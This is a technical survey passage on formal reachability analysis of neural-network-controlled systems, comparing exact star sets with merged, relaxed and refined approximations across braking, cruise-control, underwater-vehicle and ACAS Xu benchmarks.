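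Three ReLU networks run in sequence at each step. The first, with 70 hidden neurons, replaces the sonar. The second, with 64, is the controller, and the third, with 50, converts the controller's output into a change of heading and a speed. The analysis computes the output of all three exactly, but then merges the plant's states into an interval hull. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues explain that without merging, the number of sets grows quickly and each step takes longer than the last, even with parallel computing.

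The tests covered four scenarios in one-second steps. Positions within 2 m of the obstacle's centre counted as unsafe. In three scenarios, the reachable sets stayed clear of this unsafe zone until the vehicle had passed the obstacle, after 24, 29 and 30 steps. In the other, the vehicle started within 17 m of the obstacle, heading towards it, and the reachable set touched the unsafe zone at step 11. This result is inconclusive because the set may contain states the vehicle cannot reach.

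In the starting sets, each state variable could vary by only 0.0001 in either direction. In the scenario with the inconclusive result, the printed bounds for the first variable are −0.0443 and +0.0441, a range about 440 times as wide as intended. The upper bound appears to be missing a minus sign. If the program used the printed values, the wide starting set could explain the inconclusive result.

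Manzanas Lopez and colleagues give no computing times or star counts. Their study shows that merging made it feasible to analyze up to 30 steps with 184 neurons and tiny starting sets, but it doesn't show how many stars an exact analysis would have needed.

### Comparing the results

These studies differ in nearly everything that affects the amount of computation. The table's fourth column describes what NNV or StarV passes to the controller at the start of each step.

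| Benchmark | State variables | ReLU neurons | Sent to the controller | Time for 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking, exact | 2 | about 160 | all stars | 831 s |
| Braking, merged | 2 | about 160 | one box | 104 s |
| Cruise control 2019, nonlinear | 6 | 60 to 200 | one star | 210 to 3,852 s |
| Cruise control 2020, linear | 6 | 100 | one box | 9 to 19 s |
| Cruise control, StarV | not stated | 100 | stars, perhaps after discarding some | 29 s |
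| Underwater vehicle | 8 | 184 | one box | not stated |

Even the two merged analyses of linear plants are hard to compare. Cruise control has three times as many state variables as the braking car, but its analysis took about a tenth of the time. Tran and colleagues used a desktop computer with a faster processor, and their version of NNV used quick estimates of neuron ranges to avoid solving linear programs. The controllers may also split their input sets to very different degrees.

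The difference between StarV's 29 s and NNV's 9.6 s in cruise control doesn't measure how much time keeping the stars separate adds, because StarV also ran on an eight-core iMac with 128 GB of memory, used a different programming language, and checked a different property. Its paper also doesn't state the starting set. Of these studies, only the one on braking ran exact and merged analyses of the same loop on the same computer. The exact analysis took 1.2 times as long as the merged one for five steps and eight times as long for fifty.

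## Merging stars with interval hulls, convex hulls and clusters

When the list of stars grows too long, an analysis can replace several stars with one set that contains them all after a control step. The result is an over-approximation, and how many unreachable states it adds depends on the merged set's shape and how often the analysis merges.

### One box per control step

In the braking study, merging took an eighth as long as the exact analysis over 50 steps and added almost no error. Tran and colleagues compute each control step exactly and merge the stars only at the end of the step. For each new state star, the algorithm solves two linear programs per state variable to find the variable's lowest and highest values. The lowest and highest values of each variable across all the stars define the interval hull, a box that enters the next step as a single star.

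Computing the interval hull of L stars with n state variables requires 2nL linear programs, or four per star for the braking car. The resulting box has n predicate variables and 2n constraints, so merging also removes the constraints that accumulate in the exact mode. For the braking car, this limits a star to 4 + 160 = 164 constraints, compared with about 4,800 after 30 steps in the exact mode. The misplaced line in the printed pseudocode, which deletes stars in the exact mode, does no harm here because the list never holds more than one star.

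Within each step, the merged analysis keeps the link between state and control input, which the study's polyhedron and interval analyses lose. In this loop, that link evidently mattered much more than the links between distance and velocity that the box discards.

### A V-shaped reachable set

A small example shows what different merged sets add. The plant has two state variables, p and q, and the controller reads p and computes u = |p|. Two ReLU neurons are enough for this, since |p| = max(0, p) + max(0, −p). The plant follows

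p′ = p − q, q′ = u,

and starts with p between −1 and 1 and q = 0. Because q is zero at the start, the first step leaves p fixed and changes q to |p|.

The exact set after this step is a V with its tip at (0, 0) and ends at (−1, 1) and (1, 1). It consists of two stars, one per arm. The left arm contains the points (α, −α) with α between −1 and 0, and the right arm contains the points (α, α) with α between 0 and 1. Both are line segments, so the exact set has area 0. The convex hull is the filled-in V, a triangle of area 1. The interval hull is the rectangle with p between −1 and 1 and q between 0 and 1, which has area 2.

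Suppose the unsafe states are those with p between −0.1 and 0.1 and q between 0.7 and 0.9, in the gap between the arms. The exact analysis shows that they are unreachable, because q is at most 0.1 when p is this close to zero, but both hulls contain them. If the unsafe states are instead those with p ≥ 0.8 and q ≤ 0.2, the convex hull is enough to show that they are unreachable, because every point in the triangle has q ≥ |p|. The rectangle is not enough, because its corner (1, 0) is one of the unsafe states.

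| Set kept after step 1 | Area | Clears the gap | Clears the corner | Range of p after step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two exact stars | 0 | yes | yes | −2 to 0 |
| Convex hull | 1 | no | yes | −2 to 0 |
| Interval hull | 2 | no | no | −2 to 1 |

The interval hull loses the correlation between p and q, while the convex hull keeps half of it, the constraint q ≥ |p|. Both lose the link to the initial states. The interval hull is a rectangle whose two new predicate variables are unrelated to α, so an unsafe point that a linear program finds in it may not be reachable from any initial state. NNV therefore follows up a possible violation in this mode with random simulations.

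For some safety rules, these losses make no difference at the step where the analysis checks the rule. A linear expression reaches its maximum over a convex hull at a point of the original set, so a half-space that overlaps the hull also overlaps the exact set. The cruise control rule describes a half-space, so taking the convex hull of the exact set just before the check would not change the verdict. The interval hull gives the same guarantee only for limits on a single state variable, such as a maximum speed. This guarantee does not cover the cruise control rule, which combines two positions and a velocity.

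With one state variable, the reachable set is a single interval, so merging adds no unreachable states. In the folding loop, for example, merging would lose only the traceback.

### How the surplus grows

At the second step of the V example, the plant computes p − q. On the right arm, p and q are equal, so the result is 0. On the left arm, it is 2p, which ranges from −2 to 0. The rectangle also pairs p = 1 with q = 0, which raises the upper limit to 1. If p ≥ 0.5 is unsafe, the exact analysis proves the loop safe at this step, but the interval hull gives "unknown".

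The triangle gives the correct range for p, but it also leads to unreachable states. For example, its point (0, 1) moves to (−1, 0), but every reachable state with p = −1 has q = 0.5.

The surplus can also cause extra splits. From the second step on, no reachable state has a positive p, so the two exact stars never split again. The interval hull still extends to p = 1, and the controller splits it at p = 0 at every later step.

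Entesari and Fazlyab (2022), in *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes*, call this accumulation of error the wrapping effect. It can occur without a neural network. If a plant rotates a square by 45° per step, the interval hull after one step is √2 times as wide as the square. If the hull is taken after every step, it is 32 times as wide after ten steps, although the true set is still a square of the original size.

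No star splits in this rotation example, so there is nothing to merge. But Tran and colleagues' published merged mode takes the interval hull after every step, regardless of the number of stars. Skipping the hull when there is only one star would keep the analysis exact until the first split.

The braking car probably avoids most of the wrapping effect because the upper bound on its next distance comes from a corner of the box that is reachable, or close to it, which makes the bound nearly exact. That corner has the greatest distance and the lowest speed. A car that starts farthest away and slowest tends to remain so, unless the controller brakes the other cars so much harder that the order of their speeds changes. In the V example, the upper bound comes from the corner (1, 0), which the loop cannot reach.

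Another way to limit wrapping is to use the box only as input to the controller. Jiang (2023), in *Verifying AI-Controlled Hybrid Systems*, analyses controllers that choose between a few modes, such as heater on and heater off. Before each decision, the algorithm encloses the states in a box and computes which modes the controller might choose. It then follows the original initial set under each of those modes, instead of starting again from the box. Jiang saw no strong wrapping effect in a thermostat test and attributes this partly to the method and partly to the plant's lack of rotations.

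However, this method assigns the whole set to every possible mode, including states for which the controller would choose another mode. In the thermostat test, which started between 19.5 and 20.5 °C, the computed temperatures fell below the lower safety limit between times 0.8 and 1.4. Jiang attributes this to the controller's decisions, which move either the full set or none of it. The exact star method would keep only the part of the set that leads to each decision.

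### Why convex hulls are expensive

Xiang and colleagues replace the union of polytopes with its convex hull at every step, so only one polytope enters the next. Their test plant has two state variables and alternates between two pairs of matrices. The controller has four hidden neurons, two outputs and random weights. The initial set is a square with both coordinates between −1 and 1, and the unsafe set is a square of the same size centred on (4, 4).

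The analysis proved the loop safe for the first five steps. Over ten steps, the computed set overlapped the unsafe square, so the verdict was uncertain, although none of 400 simulated runs entered the square. The convex hull may not be the only cause of the overlap, because this polyhedron method also loses the link between states and controller outputs, and the example doesn't separate the two errors. Jiang warns that the error can accumulate quickly for large initial sets. He describes the hull as enclosing the controller's outputs, but in the original paper it encloses the plant states.

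Tran and colleagues also considered a single convex hull per step, but rejected it as too computationally demanding and used the interval hull instead. A convex hull is difficult to use because it can have very many facets even when the pieces are simple. For example, the convex hull of n line segments, one along each coordinate axis from −1 to 1, has only 2n corners but 2ⁿ facets. In two dimensions it is a diamond with four sides, and in three it is an octahedron with eight faces. With the eight state variables of the underwater vehicle it would have 256 facets, and with 50 variables about 10¹⁵.

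Listing corners instead doesn't solve the problem, since an n-dimensional box has 2ⁿ of them. The analysis would also have to compute either list from the stars first. Entesari and Fazlyab note that standard elimination methods for finding a polytope's exact facets after an affine map typically take doubly exponential time, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially.

Whether convex hulls are practical depends on the number of state variables. *Deephull Fast Convex Hull Approximation in High Dimensions* gives a running time of about N log N for N points in two or three dimensions with Quickhull, a standard algorithm, but calls exact computation in high dimensions an open problem. The braking car has only two state variables, so the convex hull of its pieces is a polygon. Computation time was a weaker reason to avoid the convex hull there than in cruise control, which has six variables.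 Tran and colleagues could have compared both hulls on the braking loop, but they report only the interval hull.

### Writing the hull as one larger star

The analysis can represent a convex hull exactly without finding its facets or corners. The method comes from disjunctive programming, which Egon Balas developed in the 1970s for optimisation problems where a solution must satisfy at least one of several sets of constraints. The method adds variables so that only a few constraints are needed to describe the hull.

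Suppose there are S non-empty stars. Star i has centre cᵢ, basis matrix Vᵢ and constraints Cᵢαᵢ ≤ dᵢ, which keep its predicate variables αᵢ bounded. Every point of the convex hull is a weighted average of one point from each star:

x = λ₁(c₁ + V₁α₁) + … + λ_S(c_S + V_Sα_S),

where the weights λᵢ are at least 0 and add up to 1. This is not yet a star, because it multiplies the unknowns λᵢ and αᵢ. Balas's step is to treat each product as a new variable, βᵢ = λᵢαᵢ, and to multiply the constraints of star i by λᵢ. The hull then becomes the set of all points

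x = λ₁c₁ + V₁β₁ + … + λ_Sc_S + V_Sβ_S

for which

Cᵢβᵢ ≤ λᵢdᵢ and λᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, and λ₁ + … + λ_S = 1.

Everything is now linear in λ and β, so the result is a star centred on the origin. Its basis vectors are the old centres and the old basis vectors. If λᵢ is zero, the constraints reduce to Cᵢβᵢ ≤ 0. For a bounded star, βᵢ must then be zero too, so the star contributes nothing to the average.

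For the V, let β₁ belong to the right arm and β₂ to the left arm. Both centres are at the origin, so the hull consists of the points

β₁(1, 1) + β₂(1, −1), with 0 ≤ β₁ ≤ λ₁, −λ₂ ≤ β₂ ≤ 0 and λ₁ + λ₂ = 1.

Choosing λ₁ = λ₂ = 0.5, β₁ = 0.5 and β₂ = −0.5 gives (0, 1), the midpoint of the triangle's top edge. Reaching the rectangle's corner (1, 0) would require β₁ = β₂ = 0.5, but β₂ cannot be positive.

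The merged star has S(m + 1) predicate variables if each of the S stars had m. In the V example the number rises from one to four. One merger of this kind is manageable, but repeated mergers are not. If a loop splits its star in two at every step and the analysis merges the halves each time, the number of predicate variables goes from m to 2m + 2 per step. Starting from 1, it rises to 4, 10, 22 and so on, reaching 3,070 after ten steps and about 3 × 10¹⁵ after 50. The list contains only one star, but the size of that star grows exponentially. To continue for many steps, the analysis would have to replace it with a simpler set from time to time.

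NNV has a convex hull operation. VeriVITAL's *Set Representations*, a documentation page from the Vanderbilt group that develops the tool, lists a method for the convex hull of two stars but doesn't specify whether it uses Balas's construction or whether the result is exact. The page also lists the linear-programming method for finding coordinate ranges, which is all an interval hull requires.

### Choosing the facet directions in advance

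Template polytopes lie between the interval hull and the convex hull. The analysis chooses their facet directions first, then computes the facet positions. For each direction a, it maximises a·x over each star and takes the largest result, b, so a·x ≤ b holds on every star. This takes one linear program per star and direction and avoids constructing the convex hull.

An interval hull is a template polytope with 2n directions, two for each coordinate. In the V example, adding two directions recovers the triangle. The maximum of p − q over both arms is 0, and so is the maximum of −p − q. Together these limits mean q ≥ |p|, which cuts the rectangle down to the convex hull but requires four more linear programs. No choice of directions can recover the gap between the arms, because a template polytope is always convex.

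Good directions are harder to guess for six or eight state variables. One option is to rotate the box to match sampled trajectories. Entesari and Fazlyab instead derive directions from the network's weight matrices. If the rows of a matrix C are the facet directions before an affine map with matrix W, their method uses the rows of CW† after it, where W† is the pseudo-inverse of W, which exists even when W has no inverse. The method also adapts the directions to the shape of the activation function, so the template changes from step to step.

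Their method also prevents the surplus from re-entering the controller. To find the position of a facet at step k, it maximises over the initial set, following the loop through all k steps at once, so an unreachable state in the polytope for step 10 can't affect the polytope for step 11. It divides the initial box into smaller boxes, computes bounds for each, and discards those that cannot contain the maximum, until the remaining uncertainty is as small as required. The method avoids storing many pieces, but its optimisation problems are harder because each later step involves a longer chain of networks.

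### Clusters, caps and less frequent merging

An analysis can also merge only some of its stars, which matters most when the stars form separate groups. If a vehicle can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, one convex set around all its possible positions will include the obstacle, however many facets the set has. Two sets, one for each side, can avoid the obstacle.

To form such groups, the analysis can compare the stars' interval hulls. For each pair, it can calculate how much larger the joint box is than the two separate boxes, then merge the pair with the smallest increase first. This is safer than using the distance between centres, since the centre of a star can lie outside the star. Once the analysis has found every star's box, these comparisons need no further linear programs, although 1,000 stars already make about 500,000 pairs.

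Capping the number of stars limits computation. Whenever the list exceeds K stars, the analysis merges the pairs that add the least over-approximation when combined, until K stars remain. At most K stars then enter the controller at each step, or 500 over 50 steps if K is 10. Each star can still require a lot of computation, because the controller can split it into many pieces before the next merger.

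The cap's effect on accuracy depends on the loop. The folding loop loses no accuracy even with K = 1, but in the zigzag loop any cap must eventually add unreachable states.

Dividing the initial set in advance and carrying one merged set per part through the loop also keeps the number of sets constant. If the V example divides the range of p into ten equal parts, each part produces a square with sides of 0.2, and the ten squares have a total area of 0.4 instead of 2. With 100 parts, the area falls to 0.04. The analysis also records which part each square came from, which keeps a rough link to the initial states. However, cruise control has four uncertain variables, and dividing each into ten intervals would already give 10,000 parts.

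*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) uses this approach with a box or a template polytope for each part. Its method was five times less conservative than an earlier one based on semidefinite programming, a more general and slower form of optimisation, and took 150 times less computing time. The method also replaces the exact controller analysis with linear bounds, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from dividing the initial set.

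Merging less often is another compromise. Suppose every star splits in two at each step and the analysis merges all of them into one after every fifth step. In each block of five steps, 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 stars enter the controller, or 310 over 50 steps. Merging after every step would reduce this total to 50, and never merging would raise it to about 10¹⁵.

When sets are merged less often, wrapping can also occur at fewer steps. In the rotation example, taking the interval hull after every second step adds no states, because the square has turned by 90° and fits its box exactly. Most plants don't realign with their boxes like this, but exact stars still preserve correlations until they are merged. The programs in *Polyhedral Enclosures* that cover two control steps at once rely on the same idea.

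The NNV documentation on set types lists no operation for clustering stars or capping their number, although the source code may contain one. The complexity limit of 20 in the cruise control example from VeriVITAL's *Control Systems* applies to the zonotopes that CORA uses for the plant, not to the number of stars. Clustering is more familiar in tools for hybrid systems, which switch between several sets of equations. SpaceEx, for example, has a clustering setting for the sets that pass through a switch.

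### Merging without adding states

Some stars can be merged without loss, and the technique for finding them comes from explicit model predictive control. A model predictive controller chooses each input by solving an optimisation problem over the next few control steps. For a linear plant with linear constraints and a suitable cost function, engineers can solve this problem in advance for all states. The solution divides the state space into polytopes, each with an affine control law. Neighbouring polytopes often share a law, and if their union is convex, one larger polytope can replace them without changing the controller.

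The same test works for stars that descend from one initial star. If two of them have the same centre and basis matrix after a control step, each α gives the same state in both, and only their constraints differ. If the union of their allowed α sets is convex, a single star that allows exactly that union represents both exactly. It keeps the correlations between state variables and the link to the initial states.

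To test whether the union of two stars is convex, the analysis can keep only the constraints of each star that the other also satisfies. These constraints define a set that contains every α in either star, and the union is convex exactly when the set contains no other α. The simplest case is a pair of stars that one neuron has just split, where one has α ≥ 0, the other has α ≤ 0, and all other constraints are equal. Removing the two new constraints restores the original star.

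In the earlier example of a rotating plant whose only neuron has an output weight of zero, this would keep the number of stars at one instead of growing to 2k after k steps. Such exact matches are probably rare when the neurons affect the output, since trained weights seldom produce two identical affine laws by chance.

Saturation is a more promising source of matches. The braking network cannot output more than 1, so the brake force is the same constant wherever the output reaches that limit. Pieces that differ only in how the earlier neurons produced that output can then share a law. An analysis of the braking car could merge these pieces before they enter the second network, which might otherwise split each one separately.

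The Multi-Parametric Toolbox, a MATLAB package widely used for explicit model predictive control, can merge polytopes in this way. Finding the smallest number of merged polytopes is a hard combinatorial problem, so a greedy search that merges one suitable group after another is often more practical. VeriVITAL's list of star operations includes no comparable operation.

The test misses some redundant stars. The two halves of the folding loop cover the same interval but never match, because they follow different laws. To delete one of them, the analysis would first have to establish that the other contains it. This takes one linear program per facet if the larger set comes with a list of its facets. A star has no such list, and no efficient test is known that is always correct for stars in many dimensions. Practical tests can therefore miss some cases of containment, which leaves redundant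 stars in the list but never removes a reachable state.

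## Approximate stars and other ways to avoid a split

Merging reduces the number of stars after the controller has split them. An analysis can also avoid a split at an unstable neuron by enclosing both branches of the ReLU in one convex set and passing on a single star, called an approximate star.

### The triangle relaxation

Let x be a neuron's input, y its output, and [l, u] the range of x over the star, with l < 0 < u. The exact pairs (x, y) form a bent line that runs from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then up to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains this line is the triangle with these three corners, which three constraints describe:

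y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l).

The first two hold because y is the larger of 0 and x. The third is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), which passes above the bend. The triangle has a base of length |l| and a height of u, so its area is u|l|/2. For a range from −1 to 1 the area is 0.5, and for a range from −1 to 0.1 it is 0.05. A neuron whose input range extends only slightly past zero on one side therefore adds little error.

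Antal and colleagues point out that the triangle is the tightest convex set containing a single neuron's input-output pairs. Other methods use larger shapes. A zonotope needs a parallelogram, whose area is u|l|, twice that of the triangle. The abstract-domain method DeepPoly keeps only one of the triangle's two lower constraints. For an input range from −1 to 1, its shape and the parallelogram both have an area of 1.

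To apply the triangle to a star, Tran and colleagues add a predicate variable β for the output of each neuron that isn't stable. The algorithm zeroes the neuron's old coordinate with the matrix M from the exact method, adds a basis vector that puts β in its place, and adds the three constraints with x written in terms of α. Each such step produces a single star with one more variable and three more constraints.

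The published pseudocode has an error in the third constraint. If the star's centre has the value c in the neuron's coordinate, the constant on the right-hand side should be u(c − l)/(u − l), but the pseudocode has ul(1 − c)/(u − l). For a range from −4 to 4 and c = 0, the constant should be 2, but the printed formula gives −2, so no values of α and β satisfy all the constraints. A program that followed the formula would compute an empty star and wrongly report the loop as safe.

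### Approximate stars in a control loop

Exact analysis of the folding loop needs 2ᵏ stars after k steps, or about 10¹⁵ after 50. With the triangle, the analysis has one star with 51 variables and 152 constraints after 50 steps, and it still gives the correct interval from 0 to 1. The range is exact because the next state 2x − 4y is linear, so it takes its lowest and highest values at corners of the triangle, and all three corners are exact input-output pairs.

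The approximate star also keeps part of the link to the initial states, because α remains among its variables. For every starting state, some choice of the new variables gives the true trajectory, so if no choice leads from a given α to an unsafe state, that starting state is safe. However, the link becomes less precise. In the folding loop, the state 0.5 moves to 1, but the approximate star allows any next state from 0 to 1.

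With several neurons, the relaxation can be looser than the convex hull. The exact output set of the earlier two-neuron layer, with inputs x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ over a square, is a triangle of area 2. Relaxing each neuron separately adds the points (2, 1) and (1, 2), which enlarges the output set to a pentagon of area 3.5. The point (2, 1) comes from the input (1, 1), where the second neuron's true output is 0 but its relaxation allows up to 1.

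This surplus also affects later neurons. A neuron in the next layer with input y₁ + y₂ − 2.5 is off over the whole exact set, since y₁ + y₂ never exceeds 2. Over the pentagon the sum reaches 3, so the neuron appears unstable and needs its own relaxation. Antal and colleagues note that relaxing several neurons jointly is tighter but often takes exponentially many constraints.

Over a control loop, the approximate method keeps a single star, but that star accumulates variables and constraints. If all N neurons are unstable at every step, a star that starts with m variables and p constraints has m + kN variables and p + 3kN constraints after k steps. A controller with 100 neurons would add 5,000 variables and 15,000 constraints in 50 steps. At each step, the exact method adds no variables to a star and at most one constraint per neuron. The linear programs for the neurons' ranges grow with the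 approximate star, so the total computation can be large even though it is polynomial.

Most neurons are usually stable, so actual stars are smaller. *Verification of FNN with Piecewise Linear Activation Functions Using CEGAR* (Link, 2025) gives the sizes of approximate stars for networks that control the height of a hovering drone. For one network with 12 inputs and 96 ReLU neurons, the star grew from 12 variables and 24 constraints to 39 variables and 105 constraints, an increase that 27 unstable neurons would produce. Even so, computing this one star took 29 minutes, and the result was inconclusive.

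An analysis can stop the growth by periodically replacing the star with its interval hull. NNV does this after each step in the cruise control study. With 100 unstable neurons per step, replacing the star after every fifth step would allow up to 500 extra variables.

StarV can instead remove predicate variables according to their depth. Tran and colleagues tested this on recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, as a control loop does. They proved the fewest robustness cases with the version that used strong reduction and quick range estimates, and the most with the version that computed ranges by linear programming.

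NNV also has a relaxed star, which solves fewer linear programs. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes a parameter that sets how many neuron ranges the analysis estimates rather than computes. At zero, the method is the ordinary approximate star. Higher values save computation but give wider ranges. The method remains sound because the triangle over a wider range has a higher upper edge than the one over the narrower range. However, widening a range from [−1, 1] to [−2, 2] quadruples the triangle's area.

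Constrained zonotopes, which, like stars, describe bounded polytopes, also offer a choice between exact and approximate sets. Zhang and Xu (2022) compute both for loops with linear plants in *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes*. Their linear programs give only sufficient conditions for safety, so their test is sound but not complete.

Relaxation can also produce control inputs that a brake or motor cannot deliver, because the bounds on the network's output may exceed the physical limits. Everett and colleagues append a few layers that clip the network's output to those limits, so the analysis can treat the clipping as part of the controller.

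### Precision lost in a single pass

Comparisons on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, run without a control loop, show how much precision the triangle loses. In the 2020 paper on NNV, Tran and colleagues tested safety properties φ₃ and φ₄ on every network, using four processor cores.

| Property | Method | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Unknown | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ₃ | Exact star | 42 | 3 | 0 | 1,371 |
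| φ₃ | Approximate star | 29 | 0 | 16 | 52 |
| φ₃ | Zonotope | 2 | 0 | 43 | 3 |
| φ₃ | Abstract domain | 0 | 0 | 45 | 8 |
| φ₄ | Exact star | 42 | 3 | 0 | 470 |
| φ₄ | Approximate star | 32 | 0 | 13 | 19 |
| φ₄ | Zonotope | 1 | 0 | 44 | 5 |
| φ₄ | Abstract domain | 0 | 0 | 45 | 7 |

Approximate stars took about 1/25 as long as exact stars, but they could not verify 13 of the 42 safe networks for φ₃ and 10 for φ₄, which came out as unknown. The three unsafe networks for each property also came out as unknown. The published table's caption swaps the labels for safe and unsafe networks, but the paper's discussion makes the correct labels clear.

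Zonotopes and abstract domains were faster still but proved almost nothing. Their shapes are only about twice as large as the triangle at a single neuron, but the excess passes through six hidden layers and widens the ranges in each one.

In 2025, Antal and colleagues reported newer times from their own C++ program. For φ₃, the exact method took an average of 279 s per network with eight threads, and the relaxed method took 12 s with one. For φ₄, the averages were 98 s and 11 s. The relaxed method again proved only some of the networks safe. On the drone networks it proved none of the properties, although some of them were false.

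Relaxation is not always faster. When Antal and colleagues removed the upper limit on the aircraft's own speed in φ₄, the relaxed method was slower than the exact one on most networks and proved none of them safe. An exact split of an unbounded star leaves only one half unbounded, whereas the relaxation keeps everything in one unbounded star and adds new variables that are all unbounded too.

These results cover networks with at most a few hundred neurons. A controller with 100 neurons running for 50 steps involves 5,000 neuron evaluations, so the over-approximation error can build up much more. An analysis can limit this error by using exact splits for part of the computation.

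### Exact until a budget runs out

One way to combine the methods is to set a budget of K stars in advance:

1. Run the exact analysis and count the stars after every split.
2. Once the count reaches K, stop splitting and use the triangle relaxation at every further unstable neuron.
3. Carry the K stars through the remaining control steps.
4. If none of them intersects the unsafe set, report "safe". Otherwise increase K and repeat, or report "unknown".

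A time limit can replace the star count as the trigger for the switch. Every star still over-approximates the states it covers, so a "safe" verdict is valid no matter when the switch occurs.

The main difficulty is deciding which splits to use the budget on. If every star splits in two at each control step, a budget of 1,000 stars runs out during the tenth step, and the remaining 40 steps of a 50-step analysis are entirely approximate. Splitting only neurons with large triangles, and relaxing the others from the start, would make the budget last longer. The triangle's area, u|l|/2, gives a simple way to rank neurons, although a large triangle may have little effect on the safety verdict.

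There seems to be no closed-loop study of switching from exact to approximate analysis. The closest procedure is in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), which keeps a list of sets, each pairing a box of states with a control command. At every control step, the algorithm reduces the list if it exceeds a threshold, then approximates the plant's motion and the controller's response for each remaining set. The analysis is approximate from the first step, so it does not show how much starting with exact analysis would help.

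### Approximate first, exact where necessary

The opposite order starts with the relaxation and adds splits only when the verdict is unknown. Link uses counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), a general method for improving an over-approximation:

1. Compute an approximate star for the whole network. If it misses the unsafe set, report "safe".
2. Otherwise, pick a point in the overlap and trace it back through the network.
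3. If a real input leads to the point, report "unsafe".
4. If no real input does, find the neuron whose relaxation introduced the point.
5. Replace that relaxation with an exact split, then repeat the analysis.

The method is complete because in the worst case it replaces every relaxation and becomes the exact analysis, but it may reach a verdict much earlier.

Link compared the fastest version with exact analysis on eight drone networks, allowing one hour per task. Each of the 12 inputs could vary by 0.01 in either direction. The table leaves out three unsafe networks, on which the exact analysis was faster.

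| Network | Output stars, exact | Time, exact (s) | Output stars, refined | Time, refined (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC1 | 25 | 13 | 4 | 12 |
| AC2 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| AC3 | 81 | 159 | 2 | 87 |
| AC4 | – | over 3,600 | 4 | 1,556 |
| AC7 | 88 | 140 | 14 | 314 |

Refinement reduced the number of output stars on every network in the table but saved substantial time on only two. On AC7 it produced a sixth as many stars but took more than twice as long. Its stars had up to 20 variables and 48 constraints, compared with 12 variables and at most 32 constraints in the exact analysis. Tracing points back also required many feasibility checks.

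When the inputs could vary by 0.1, refinement finished none of the eight networks within an hour. Exact analysis finished one, AC1, in 38 minutes with 2,660 stars. Refinement also depends on which point it picks. For one input to a network that classifies sonar signals, refinement took 17 minutes and exact analysis took 7 seconds.

According to Link, Stanley Bak's tool nnenum avoids the tracing by replacing the first relaxation in the network with an exact split, whether or not that relaxation caused the problem. In the StarV paper, nnenum found a violation of property φ₂ on ACAS Xu network N1_6 in 1.6 s, while NNV took 13,740 s. Most of this difference probably comes from nnenum stopping at the first violation, whereas NNV looks for all of them.

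Tracing a spurious point to the relaxation that caused it is harder in a control loop, because a spurious point at step 30 may come from a relaxation at any earlier step, and each refinement changes all the sets that follow. Link's largest network has 448 ReLU neurons, while a 100-neuron controller requires 500 neuron evaluations in five control steps.

There is closed-loop evidence for refining only where the safety verdict requires it, though not with exact star splits. *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, 2024) uses the safety constraints to decide which over-approximated sets to tighten. A set far from every unsafe state can stay loose without immediate harm. The method verified a loop on which other approaches either failed or needed up to 60 times as much time and 40 times as much memory.

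*Closing the Loop* (2026) applies branch and bound to neural feedback systems with nonlinear plants. The method computes bounds for the whole problem and divides it into smaller cases only if the bounds do not settle the question. The problem can include disturbances and a different unsafe set at each step. Both the plant and the ReLUs introduce approximation error, so splitting neurons exactly would not remove all of it.

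### Splitting the initial set

An analysis can also leave the neurons relaxed and divide the initial set. A smaller set of starting states gives each neuron a narrower input range, so fewer neurons are unstable and their triangles are smaller.

Suppose a neuron's input is x₁ + x₂ and both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. The input ranges from −2 to 2, so the triangle has an area of 2. Dividing the square into 100 equal squares makes the neuron stable on 90 of them. On the ten squares that the switching boundary crosses, the input ranges from −0.2 to 0.2, so the triangle has an area of 0.02.

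An exact split would remove the error and produce only two stars. Dividing the initial set is less efficient here because its cuts are parallel to the coordinate axes, while the neuron's boundary is diagonal. But the number of parts stays constant over the loop.

Everett and colleagues use simulation to decide which parts to divide:

1. Choose random starting states, simulate the loop, and record the lowest and highest value of each state variable at every step.
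2. Compute over-approximate reachable sets for the whole initial set.
3. Find the part whose computed sets extend farthest beyond the simulated ranges.
4. Divide that part, recompute the reachable sets for the new parts, and return to step 3 until the result is good enough or time runs out.

The first pass treats the entire initial set as one part. Later passes concentrate on dividing the parts that make the computed ranges too wide, rather than dividing every region equally. The simulations only guide the division, and the guarantee comes from the over-approximate sets, which cover every starting state.

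Comparing with simulated ranges works best when safety depends on individual state variables. A part can lie well inside the overall ranges and still cause an unknown verdict, for example if the unsafe set is in a gap between two groups of trajectories. In that case, it would be more useful to choose the part whose computed set overlaps the unsafe set.

Dividing the inputs can be faster than exact neuron splitting on a single pass through the network. ReluVal, which repeatedly divides input ranges and computes bounds on each part, decided all 45 ACAS Xu networks in the NNV comparison. It took 416 s for φ₃ and 27 s for φ₄, compared with 1,371 s and 470 s for exact stars. These networks have only five inputs, which helps keep the number of parts manageable.

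### Discarding improbable stars

StarV's faster mode discards every star whose probability is below a threshold. A star's probability is the chance that the initial state lies in the part of the initial set that the star covers. The mode adds the discarded stars' total probability to the upper bound on the chance of a violation, as though every state in them were unsafe.

The threshold limits the number of stars no matter how often they split. The stars cover separate parts of the initial set, so their probabilities add up to at most 1. With a threshold of 0.00001, at most 100,000 stars can remain.

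The StarV paper reports an extreme case for ACAS Xu network N1_6 and property φ₂:

| | Exact | Threshold 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| Output sets | 376,352 | 4,874 |
| Unsafe output sets | 80,621 | 2,662 |
| Lower bound on violation probability | 0.0000091 | 0.0000039 |
| Upper bound on violation probability | 0.0000091 | 0.0538 |
| Time (s) | 1,287 | 228 |

Filtering removed almost 99% of the output sets and cut the time by more than four fifths, but it made the upper bound about 6,000 times as high. Each discarded star had a probability below 0.00001, so more than 5,000 of them are needed to reach the total of almost 0.054. The lower bound also fell by more than half, so most of the actual violation probability was in stars that the filter removed.

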